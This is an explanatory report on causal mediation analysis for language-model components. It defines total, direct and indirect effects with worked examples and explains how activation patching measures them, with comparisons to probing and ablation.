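# Causal Mediation Analysis of Neural Network Components

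## What is being asked when a part of a network is called a mediator?

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for splitting the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and psychologists use it to study people, for instance to work out how much of a treatment's benefit comes from a change in habits that the treatment brings about. Since 2020, researchers have also used it on artificial neural networks, mostly language models. There the mediator is a part of the network, such as a single neuron, and researchers ask how much of the input's influence on the output passes through it.

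### Inside a language model

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Almost all of today's models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

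The vector at each word position works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, a standard layer makes two additions to the stream, one from an attention block and one from a feedforward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP):

h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original word vectors plus the output of every block so far, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Each component's contribution is therefore a separate term in a sum, and an experimenter can study the component by replacing that term with another value.

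Attention moves information between word positions. Each attention block contains several heads that operate in parallel. In models that write from left to right, a head computes a set of weights for each position over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the position's vector. The smallest standard version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. The MLP treats each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the list back to the vector's original length. Strictly speaking, the numbers in the longer list are the neurons, but some researchers use the term more loosely. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call any single coordinate of a layer's output a neuron.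 After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score for each word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

In a worked example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a language model given "The nurse said that" assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" and about 3.1% to "he" as the next word. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. The question is which particular heads and neurons carried the effect of that word change to the probabilities.

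### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001) gives the standard illustration of a mediator. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease, or may strengthen or weaken the drug. A causal graph shows each of these variables as a point, with an arrow from every cause to whatever it affects. Two routes lead from the drug to the disease, one direct and one through the headache and the aspirin. Aspirin is a mediator because it is on the second route.

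An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. This differs from observing the variable. In the drug example, patients who take aspirin might recover more often than patients who don't, even if aspirin did nothing, because a larger share of them got the drug. Giving patients aspirin regardless of whether they got the drug would show that aspirin had no effect.

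A counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same individual under circumstances that did not occur. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. In his theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would have occurred with the second but not without it. Mueller and colleagues take this theory as the starting point for causal work on networks.

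Mediation needs both notions at once. Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would work as well if it no longer caused the headache. Pearl points out that a trial with everyone on the same dose of aspirin would not answer this, because people also take aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug, and in differing amounts. The relevant comparison gives each patient the drug and the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. To isolate the effect through aspirin, one withholds the drug and gives each patient the amount of aspirin he or she would have taken with it. Any change in recovery is then due to the aspirin that the drug would have prompted. There is no simpler way to isolate this effect, because no variable can be held fixed to block the direct path in the way that fixing everyone's aspirin blocks the indirect one.

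Splitting a treatment's effect into direct and indirect effects can be misleading, as one of Pearl's hypothetical patients shows. This patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero therefore has no effect. If aspirin does nothing by itself, giving it without the drug has no effect either. Yet the treatment cures the patient, because the drug and the aspirin work together, so the two null results don't show that either one is irrelevant. The same thing can happen in networks, because they contain many nonlinear steps.

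### From patients to neurons

Changing the input from "The nurse said that" (the baseline) to "The man said that" (the treatment) corresponds to giving the drug. A neuron at the position of the changed word corresponds to the aspirin, since the input determines its value and its value affects the output. The outcome is a score that the experimenter calculates from the output, here the ratio of "he" to "she". To test the neuron, Vig and colleagues run the model on the nurse sentence but set that one neuron to the value it takes on the man sentence, which corresponds to giving the aspirin without the drug. If the ratio moves from 0.14 towards 13.1, some of the effect of the changed word passes through the neuron.

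A neural network's causal graph is easier to establish than an epidemiologist's, because the arrows in it are the operations in the program. An epidemiologist has to argue for every arrow and may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's full computation as the causal graph and every component in it as a possible mediator.

But this makes nearly every component from the changed word onwards a mediator, since nearly all of them lie on some path to the output. (In a left-to-right model, the vector for "The" does not, because "The" comes before "nurse" and attention heads can't attend to later words.) Researchers therefore learn almost nothing from knowing that a neuron lies on a path. They want to know how much of the effect it carries, compared with the total effect and with other neurons.

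Whether a component is a mediator also depends on which inputs are compared. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, as a treatment's effect is relative to a control. A neuron might mediate much of the effect of changing "nurse" to "man" on the pronoun ratio, but none of the effect of changing "nurse" to "nurses" on the form of the next verb. So the claim that a neuron is a mediator is incomplete without the two inputs and the outcome. It is also weaker than the claim that the neuron represents gender, which would have to hold across many inputs and need other evidence.

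Researchers must also choose what to count as one part. They have used single neurons, attention heads, whole layers and groups of any of these. A layer with n neurons has 2^n subsets, which is too many to try them all. Single neurons are also not always the natural unit. Barez and colleagues review evidence that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which has led many researchers to look instead for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. Directions may be easier to interpret, but finding them requires an additional tool, such as a classifier trained on the network's activations.

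### Why probing was not enough

Probing classifiers were popular well before anyone applied mediation analysis to language models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probing classifier as a second, usually small, model that learns to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the original model's internal vectors. If the probe predicts well, the vectors contain information about the property. Researchers reported many such findings between 2016 and 2019.

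The experimenter trains the original model on its own task, then uses it only as a source of vectors for the probe. This procedure doesn't test whether the original model relies on the information the probe finds. In causal terms, a successful probe is evidence that the input affects the component, but it doesn't show whether that information influences the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can recover information that a model does not need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from the resulting vectors with around 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on the same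 amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When that architecture was trained on the full training set, starting from random word vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe could tell from BERT's vectors whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. When they deleted every direction from which a linear probe could read this property, BERT's word-prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Deleting broad part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while deleting the same number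 of random directions cut it only to 89.65%. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

The phrase-boundary result has limits. The deletion took place just before the final prediction, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. When BERT had to predict words hidden from it, which is closer to how it was trained, the same deletion lowered its accuracy by a little under one percentage point. Still, a researcher who had only the 85% figure could not have known any of this.

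Sometimes a probe does find something that the network uses. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. Just after the network read the subject, they adjusted its internal state slightly in the direction that moved a probe's guess towards the right answer. The network then gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) changed the activations of individual neurons in translation systems and altered the translations in predictable ways.

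By 2020 several groups had moved from reading a network's internal states to changing them. Vig and colleagues added a way to measure how much of the effect of a particular change in the input passes through a particular component. Erasing a property shows what happens without it, and changing a state slightly shows that the state matters, but neither measures that share. Measuring it requires running the network on one input while giving the component the value it would have had under the other, as in the aspirin example.

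### Treating the same patient twice

With real patients, that arrangement runs into what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same unit's response to both a treatment and its alternative. In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so we can never observe the score the child would have had that year on the standard programme. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by comparing group averages instead of individual responses.

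Even randomisation is not enough to measure mediation. Pearl, following the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, explains that the only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug is to give that patient the drug, which removes the patient from the untreated group. Researchers would have to test the same people twice. Studies of people therefore have to rely on assumptions about quantities that no one can observe.

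Holland allowed that causal effects are easier to learn for some objects. Most of us believe we know what a light switch does because we can flick it and look. That belief assumes that the response does not depend on when we try the switch (temporal stability) and that trying one setting does not change the response to the next (causal transience). A patient may not meet either assumption, but a trained network with fixed weights meets both, at least up to small rounding differences between runs. The network produces the same probabilities for the nurse sentence tomorrow as today, and running the man sentence in between does not change the network.

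An experimenter can therefore run the man sentence and record the neuron's value, run the nurse sentence untouched, and run the nurse sentence again with the neuron set to the recorded value. The experimenter then observes every quantity in the comparison on the same sentence. Researchers still average over many sentences to learn how general an effect is, but they can also look up the effect for any single sentence.

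## How are total, direct and indirect effects defined?

An experimenter can run a network on two inputs, with and without swapping the mediator's value. Total, direct and indirect effects are each the difference between two of the resulting outcomes. The definitions come from research on people, mainly Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) and Pearl's 2001 paper. They don't require the equations involved to have a particular form, so they also apply to neural networks.

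### Four outcomes from two inputs

Let A be the input, with a as the treatment and a' as the baseline. The mediator takes the value M(a) under the treatment and M(a') under the baseline. Y(a, m) is the outcome when the experimenter sets the input to a and the mediator to m. Setting the mediator to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing, so Y(a, M(a)) equals Y(a), the outcome when only the input is set, and Y(a', M(a')) equals Y(a'). The two mixed outcomes occur only with an intervention on the mediator. Y(a, M(a')) combines the treatment with the mediator's baseline value, and Y(a', M(a)) combines the baseline with its treated value.

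A made-up system with two equations is enough to show how every effect works:

M = A

Y = 1 + 2A + 3M + 4AM

The treatment is A = 1 and the baseline is A = 0. The input adds 2 to the outcome by itself and the mediator adds 3 by itself. The product term, 4AM, adds another 4, but only when both are at 1. The four outcomes are:

| | Mediator at M(a') = 0 | Mediator at M(a) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Input a' (A = 0)** | Y(a') = 1 | Y(a', M(a)) = 4 |
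| **Input a (A = 1)** | Y(a, M(a')) = 3 | Y(a) = 10 |

In the earlier language-model example, the top left cell is the unmodified run on the nurse sentence, and the bottom right cell is the unmodified run on the man sentence. The top right cell is the run on the nurse sentence with one neuron set to its value from the man sentence.

The total effect (TE) is the whole change that switching the input causes, by whatever route:

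TE = Y(a) − Y(a') = 10 − 1 = 9

A randomised trial estimates the average total effect, but researchers do not always want the total effect. Pearl gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant. That number varies with marital status and many other factors that do not change the pill's direct effect on the blood, so the direct effect is the better quantity to apply to other populations.

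### Two ways to hold the mediator still

A direct effect is the effect of switching the input while the mediator stays unchanged. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that definitions of a direct effect differ only in what "unchanged" means.

One option is to choose a value m and impose it on everyone. This gives the controlled direct effect (CDE), which the same paper traces to work by Robins in 1986:

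CDE(m) = Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)

In the example, CDE(m) is 2 + 4m, so CDE(0) is 3 − 1 = 2 and CDE(1) is 10 − 4 = 6. A CDE therefore means little unless it is reported with its value of m. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) illustrates this with a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke or to stop. The mediator is high blood pressure one month later, and the outcome is a heart attack within three months. CDE(1) is the effect of smoking if everyone had high blood pressure, and CDE(0) is its effect if nobody did. One can be zero when the other is not.

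The alternative is to leave each person's mediator at whatever value it would have had under the baseline. This gives the natural direct effect (NDE):

NDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') = 3 − 1 = 2

Robins and Greenland introduced the natural direct effect (NDE) as the "pure" direct effect. Robins and Richardson note that Pearl adopted this definition and changed the name to "natural". Pearl calls the controlled direct effect (CDE) prescriptive, because the researcher sets the mediator's value, and the NDE descriptive, because the value depends on how each individual actually behaves. Computing an individual's NDE therefore requires knowing what value the mediator would have taken for that individual under the baseline, while computing a CDE does not.

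Discrimination law uses the natural direct effect (NDE). Pearl quotes an American court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and everything else been the same. "Everything else" refers to the applicant's own qualifications, not a standard set that the court picks for all applicants. If men are the baseline and qualifications are the mediator, the average NDE is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them.

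In the worked example, the NDE equals CDE(0) only because the mediator's baseline value is 0. If the baseline value were 0 for half the units and 1 for the other half, the average NDE would be 4, halfway between CDE(0) and CDE(1). Pearl shows that in simple models without confounding, the average NDE is a weighted average of the CDEs, with each CDE weighted by how common its mediator value is under the baseline.

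The NDE can also be zero when the CDE is not. For the aspirin patient from the previous section, in whom the drug works only with aspirin, the NDE is zero, but the CDE is nonzero if the researcher fixes the aspirin at a sufficient dose.

Robins also proposed a third definition in 1986, which considers only people whose mediator the treatment would not change. Any effect of the treatment on them must be direct, so the definition does not require a hypothetical intervention on the mediator. But Robins and Richardson point out that researchers cannot identify these people, and that there may be none if the mediator is continuous. The definition is of little use for networks because changing a word usually shifts the activations that depend on it at least slightly.

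### Two indirect effects

The natural indirect effect (NIE) reverses the roles. The input stays at the baseline and only the mediator moves to its treated value:

NIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = 4 − 1 = 3

In the hiring case, this is how much the hiring of men would change if they had the qualifications they would have had as women, but employers still saw them as men. Pearl connects this quantity to a policy that forbids employers to ask about sex. If nothing else reveals an applicant's sex, any remaining difference in hiring must come from qualifications.

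The total indirect effect (TIE) measures the mediator's contribution from the other end. It starts with the treatment in place and returns only the mediator to its baseline value:

TIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = 10 − 3 = 7

The NIE is the part of the effect that comes from changing the mediator alone, without otherwise applying the treatment. The TIE is the part that would disappear if the treatment were applied but the mediator had not changed. They differ by 4 in the example because the product term depends on both the input and the mediator. Changing only the mediator does not add those 4 points, but restoring it while the treatment stays in place removes them.

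### How the effects add up

To split the total effect, one adds and subtracts the outcome with the treatment and the baseline mediator:

TE = Y(a) − Y(a')

= [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')]

= TIE + NDE

In the example, 9 = 7 + 2. This identity requires no assumption about the equations, since it follows from arithmetic once Y(a) and Y(a, M(a)) are the same. The gap between the two indirect effects is the interaction (INT):

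INT = TIE − NIE = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

In numbers, 10 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 4. Replacing the TIE with NIE + INT gives the three-part version:

TE = NDE + NIE + INT

or 9 = 2 + 3 + 4. The interaction is the part of the effect that appears only when the input changes on its direct route and the mediator changes too. The NDE and the NIE therefore add up to the total effect only if the interaction is zero. In the aspirin patient, both are zero and the interaction is the entire effect.

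If the outcome equation had no product term, so that Y = 1 + 2A + 3M, the NDE would still be 2 and the NIE 3, but the total effect would be 5 and the interaction zero. The interaction is zero in every linear model without a product term. Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, show that in such models the CDE equals the NDE, and the NIE is the effect of the input on the mediator multiplied by the effect of the mediator on the outcome. Older mediation studies mostly used this product. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains that such methods assume the exposure and the mediator do not interact.

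The interaction is zero whenever the outcome is the sum of a function of the input and a function of the mediator, even if these functions are nonlinear. It is also zero if changing the input does not change the mediator.

Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale of the outcome. Suppose the four outcomes were 1 at the baseline, 2 with only the input changed, 3 with only the mediator changed, and 6 with both changed. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, but on a logarithmic scale it is log 6 − log 3 − log 2 + log 1 = 0. Pearl allows researchers to measure effects as ratios or proportional changes but uses differences throughout, as most authors do. For a language model, the outcome could be a probability, a ratio of probabilities or the logarithm of that ratio, and a component may show an interaction on one scale but not another.

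Researchers often report the share of the total effect that passes through the mediator. When there is an interaction, this share depends on which indirect effect they divide by the total effect. In the example, it is 33% using the NIE and 78% using the TIE.

The share is even harder to interpret when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Chetty and Imai discuss a study of Taiwanese families in which the treatment is having a second child who is a boy, the mediator is the number of siblings, and the outcome is whether the eldest child, a girl, goes to university. A brother may take resources from her, but parents who have a son also tend to have fewer children afterwards, which leaves more for each child. In an analysis that used twin births to isolate the effect of family size, the indirect effect was 0.0224 and the direct effect was −0.0203, with standard errors of about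 0.01 each. The total effect was only 0.0021, so dividing the indirect effect by it would give a share of more than 1,000%.

The identities still hold for averages over many people or sentences, but multiplying average effects can give the wrong answer, even without an interaction. Suppose the treatment raises one person's mediator by 3, and each unit of the mediator lowers that person's outcome by 1. In a second person, the treatment lowers the mediator by 1, and each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by 3. The NIE is −3 for both people. But the average effect of the treatment on the mediator and the average effect of the mediator on the outcome are both +1, so their product is +1 instead of −3. Chetty and Imai give the general form of this problem. Experimenters studying a network can avoid it by computing the NIE for each sentence and then averaging.

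### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* notes that the controlled direct effect has no generally defined indirect counterpart. As in the aspirin example, there is no variable that a researcher could hold fixed to block the direct route. Holding the input fixed does not help either, because then nothing changes the mediator. A researcher could set the mediator to two values and compare the outcomes, but that measures an effect of the mediator and leaves out how much the input changes it.

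Subtracting the CDE from the total effect does not, in general, give an indirect effect. In the example, the remainder is 7 when the mediator is fixed at 0 and 3 when it is fixed at 1. These equal the TIE and the NIE, but only because 0 and 1 are the values that the mediator takes naturally. With the mediator fixed at 2, the CDE is 10 and the remainder is −1, even though every coefficient in the system is positive.

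The remainder can also be large when no effect passes through the mediator. Suppose M is always 1, whatever the input. The total effect is then 10 − 4 = 6 and CDE(0) is still 2, so the remainder is 4. None of this is an indirect effect, because the input does not change the mediator. It comes from the product term, which the researcher removed by setting the mediator to 0. Naimi and colleagues (2014) accordingly describe controlled indirect effects as hard to conceptualise, and say that researchers define them by comparing the total effect with the CDE only when the exposure and the mediator do not interact. In that case the CDE is the same at every fixed value of the mediator, and subtracting it from the total effect gives the NIE.

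The subtraction is still useful in practice. If doctors can remove the mediator, for instance by treating everyone's high blood pressure, the total effect minus CDE(0) is the part of the exposure's harm that they would prevent. Robins and Greenland show that a trial can estimate this preventable fraction even when the exposure and the mediator interact, although the same trial cannot separate the direct and indirect effects.

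Other researchers have defined interventional effects, which lie between the controlled and natural kinds. These effects use a mediator value drawn at random from the population's values under the other condition, instead of the value each person would have had under that condition. Chetty and Imai show that the interventional direct and indirect effects add up to their own total, which may differ from the ordinary total effect. The main advantage of interventional effects is that researchers can estimate them from data under weaker assumptions. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) recommends choosing among all these effects according to what the researcher wants to learn. In a network, the experimenter can look up the value that the same sentence would have produced under the other condition, so a random draw is less necessary.

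### VanderWeele's four-way decomposition

The case in which M is always 1 reveals something that the three-part identity hides. The mediator there transmits nothing, and yet the input's direct effect is 6 when it would be only 2 if the mediator were absent. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele separated these two contributions by splitting the NDE. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out the resulting four components, for any fixed reference value m* of the mediator:

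- The controlled direct effect, CDE(m*) = Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*), is due to neither mediation nor interaction when m* stands for the absence of the mediator.
- The reference interaction, INTref(m*) = NDE − CDE(m*), arises because the mediator's baseline value differs from m* and alters what the input does. The input does not have to change the mediator for this to happen.
- The mediated interaction, INTmed, is the quantity called INT above. It requires the input to change the mediator, and the effect of the input to depend on the mediator's value.
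- The pure indirect effect, PIE, is the NIE. It is due to mediation alone.

The total effect is the sum of all four. The table gives their values for the worked example with two choices of m*. It also gives their values for two variants with the same outcome equation, one where the mediator is always 1 and one where it rises from 1 to 2.

| Mediator and reference value | CDE(m*) | INTref(m*) | INTmed | PIE | TE |
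|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = A, m* = 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| M = A, m* = 1 | 6 | −4 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| M = 1, m* = 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| M = 1 + A, m* = 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 13 |

Changing the reference value, which the researcher chooses, shifts part of the total effect between the CDE and the reference interaction. It doesn't change the mediated interaction or the PIE, which depend only on the system and the two inputs. For a neuron, a reference value of zero has no special meaning unless the neuron contributes nothing when its value is zero.

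Epidemiologists have used the decomposition when a mediator plausibly acts in several ways at once. *Exploring How the Interplay Between Neighborhood Perceptions and Social Cohesion* applies it to residents' feelings of being unsafe in 2004, their neighbourhood's social cohesion in 2011, and their self-rated health in 2014. Feeling unsafe might harm health whatever the level of cohesion, which would be a controlled direct effect. It might do more harm in neighbourhoods that would have had little cohesion anyway, which would be a reference interaction. If feeling unsafe reduces cohesion, and low cohesion harms health even among people who feel safe, there is a pure indirect effect. If feeling unsafe reduces cohesion, and the loss makes feeling unsafe more harmful, there is a mediated interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated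 interaction*, argue that mediated interaction can be informative in its own right, although statistical analyses often treat it as a nuisance.

### Two quantities with the same name

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings in the literature. Pearl defines it with the input held at the baseline, which gives 3 in the worked example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, defines it with the input held at the treatment, which gives 7. The paper follows VanderWeele's usage and calls Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect, a name that goes back to Robins and Greenland. Chetty and Imai avoid the ambiguity by adding the input value to the name, writing NIE(0) and NIE(1) for the two indirect effects and NDE(0) and NDE(1) for two direct effects. NDE(1), the direct effect with the mediator at its treated value, is also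 called the total direct effect.

| Quantity | Name used here | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Chetty and Imai | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | NIE | PIE | NIE(0) | 3 |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | TIE | NIE | NIE(1) | 7 |
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | NDE | PDE (pure direct effect) | NDE(0) | 2 |
| Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | total direct effect | not named | NDE(1) | 6 |

In this report, "natural indirect effect" and NIE always have Pearl's meaning. If a paper uses either term for the TIE, its results appear here as TIE.

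The two indirect effects are easy to confuse because swapping the baseline and the changed input turns one into the other, apart from the sign. Pearl proves that the total effect of going from a' to a equals the NDE of that change minus the NIE of the reverse change. In the example, the reverse NIE starts at 10 and moves only the mediator back to 0, which gives 3 − 10 = −7. This is the TIE of the original change with the opposite sign. So if one researcher uses the nurse sentence as the baseline and another uses the man sentence, both can follow Pearl's definition and get NIEs of different sizes for the same neuron.

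## How are these effects measured in a network?

Measuring these effects takes four runs of the network, two unmodified and two in which the experimenter replaces one internal value. Researchers usually call this replacement "activation patching", though some call it an "interchange intervention" or a "resample ablation".

### The patching procedure

The experimenter first chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, and an outcome that the difference should affect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses "The manager" and "The managers", and compares the network's scores for "is" and "are" as the next word. Ideally both prompts split into the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The procedure is then:

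1. Run the network on the baseline prompt. Record the outcome, Y(a'), and store the value of every component, M(a').
2. Run it on the treatment prompt. Record Y(a) and store every M(a).
3. Run the baseline prompt again, but replace the chosen component's value with M(a). Let the rest of the run continue normally and record Y(a', M(a)).
4. Run the treatment prompt again with the component set to M(a'), and record Y(a, M(a')).
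5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each further component, then start again with a new pair of prompts. Average each effect over the pairs.

| Effect | Subtraction |
|---|---|
| TE | outcome of step 2 − outcome of step 1 |
| NIE | outcome of step 3 − outcome of step 1 |
| NDE | outcome of step 4 − outcome of step 1 |
| TIE | outcome of step 2 − outcome of step 4 |

In step 3, everything the network computes before the chosen component stays as it was under the baseline, while everything after it responds to a mixture of the two prompts. The NIE therefore covers all routes from the component to the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that the NIE also includes whatever earlier components contributed to M(a). A component near the end of the network can have a large NIE just because it passes on what earlier components computed.

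### The nurse sentence in numbers

In the nurse example, the ratio of "he" to "she" is Y(a') = 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14 in the baseline run and Y(a) = 31.5/2.4 ≈ 13.1 in the treatment run, a difference of about 13.0. But the ratio varies a great deal from one sentence to another, so Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the baseline outcome:

TE = (Y(a) − Y(a')) / Y(a') = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The NDE and the NIE are also changes in the ratio divided by its baseline value. For a single sentence, the identities between the effects still hold because every term has the same divisor. An average over sentences, however, gives more weight to those with a small baseline ratio. A rise of 0.1 counts as about 0.7 if the ratio starts at 0.14, but as 10 if it starts at 0.01.

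A hypothetical neuron illustrates how the remaining runs are used in the calculation. Suppose that setting the neuron to its "man" value in the nurse run raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, and that setting it to its "nurse" value in the man run lowers the ratio from 13.1 to 10. The table lists the resulting effects, measured on both Vig and colleagues' scale and a logarithmic scale.

| Effect | Relative to the baseline ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
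|---|---|---|
| TE | 92.6 | 4.54 |
| NDE | 70.4 | 4.27 |
| NIE | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| INT | 21.1 | −0.42 |
| TIE | 22.1 | 0.27 |

The neuron's TIE is 22 times its NIE on the first scale but smaller than its NIE on the second, where the interaction is negative. The logarithm of the ratio equals the logit difference, which is the gap between the network's raw scores for "he" and "she". Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and each addition shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. The same addition might change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

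### Which part to replace

The procedure works for any part of the network. Choosing which kind of part to test is mostly a trade-off between the number of parts and how much a positive result explains. The table compares the usual options, with counts for the smallest standard GPT-2.

| Part | Number | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a whole layer | 12 | Quick to search | Mixes too much information to explain a behaviour |
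| Output of an attention head | 144 | Few enough to test them all | One head often has several functions |
| Attention weights of a head | 144 | Isolate which words the head draws on | Miss changes in what the head copies from those words |
| Neuron (one coordinate of a layer's output) | 9,216 | Fine-grained, and needs no extra tools | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
| Direction or subspace | Infinite | Can capture a concept spread over many neurons | Researchers have to learn it from data |
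| Sparse autoencoder feature | Depends on the autoencoder | Usually easier to interpret than a neuron | Depends on the autoencoder |

Mueller and colleagues point out that a whole layer's output is a bottleneck, since all the information that reaches later layers passes through it. If the experimenter copies this output from the man run into the nurse run at every word position, all later layers compute the same thing as in the man run. The NIE then equals the total effect and the NDE is zero, whichever layer is patched. Patching the residual stream at one position at a time is more informative, because it shows the depth at which the difference between the prompts has moved from one word to another.

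To patch a direction, the experimenter changes only one component of the vector. If h(a') and h(a) are a layer's vectors under the two prompts and u is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

h(new) = h(a') + [u · (h(a) − h(a'))] u

This vector has the treated value along u and the baseline value in every perpendicular direction. If u points along a single neuron's axis, the formula reduces to patching that neuron.

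Finding a useful u usually requires a hypothesis about what the network computes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives the example of carrying the one in addition. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If a subspace holds the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the network's answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search adjusts a subspace until such replacements produce the predicted answers as often as possible.

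Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without a hypothesis in advance. It is a separate network that learns a long list of features and rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few of them. Each feature has a direction and a strength, and the experimenter patches a feature by changing its strength. However, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, this decomposition is not unique. Another autoencoder might divide the same vector differently, so a feature's NIE depends on the autoencoder that produced the feature.

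In the MIB tests, learned subspaces did best overall, and autoencoder features did no better than neurons. One test looked for where Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, represents the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice science question. Averaged over layers, replacing a learned subspace gave the predicted answer 76% of the time, compared with 63% for a selected set of neurons and 54% for a selected set of autoencoder features. When the test looked for the carry in addition in the same model, all three scored between 31% and 33%. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the model may not add in this way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a competition on the same benchmark used non-linear methods to improve substantially on the earlier results, so some concepts may not lie along straight directions.

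### What to put in its place

Natural effects require the value that the component takes under the other prompt. MIB uses such values throughout, partly because the component actually takes them. The choice of the second prompt determines which components the experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that deal with the language of the prompt. Neither patch finds a component that does the same thing in both prompts, even if the model could not answer without it.

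An ablation replaces a component's value with zero or with its average over many prompts. This sets the mediator to a fixed value m, as in a controlled direct effect (CDE). Measuring the CDE requires running both prompts with the component set to m, but an ablation study usually runs one prompt with and without the replacement. The difference, Y(a) − Y(a, m), is an effect of the mediator alone, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) does not count as an indirect effect.

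The effect of ablating a component can differ greatly from its indirect effect. In the made-up system of the previous section, Y = 1 + 2A + 3M + 4AM, suppose that M is 1 for every input. Setting M to zero in the treated run lowers the outcome from 10 to 3, which makes M look important. However, the NIE and TIE through M are both zero, because the input does not change M. Ablation is therefore a reasonable way to find everything that a behaviour depends on, including parts that do the same thing under both prompts, but a poor way to find which parts transmit the effect of changing the prompt.

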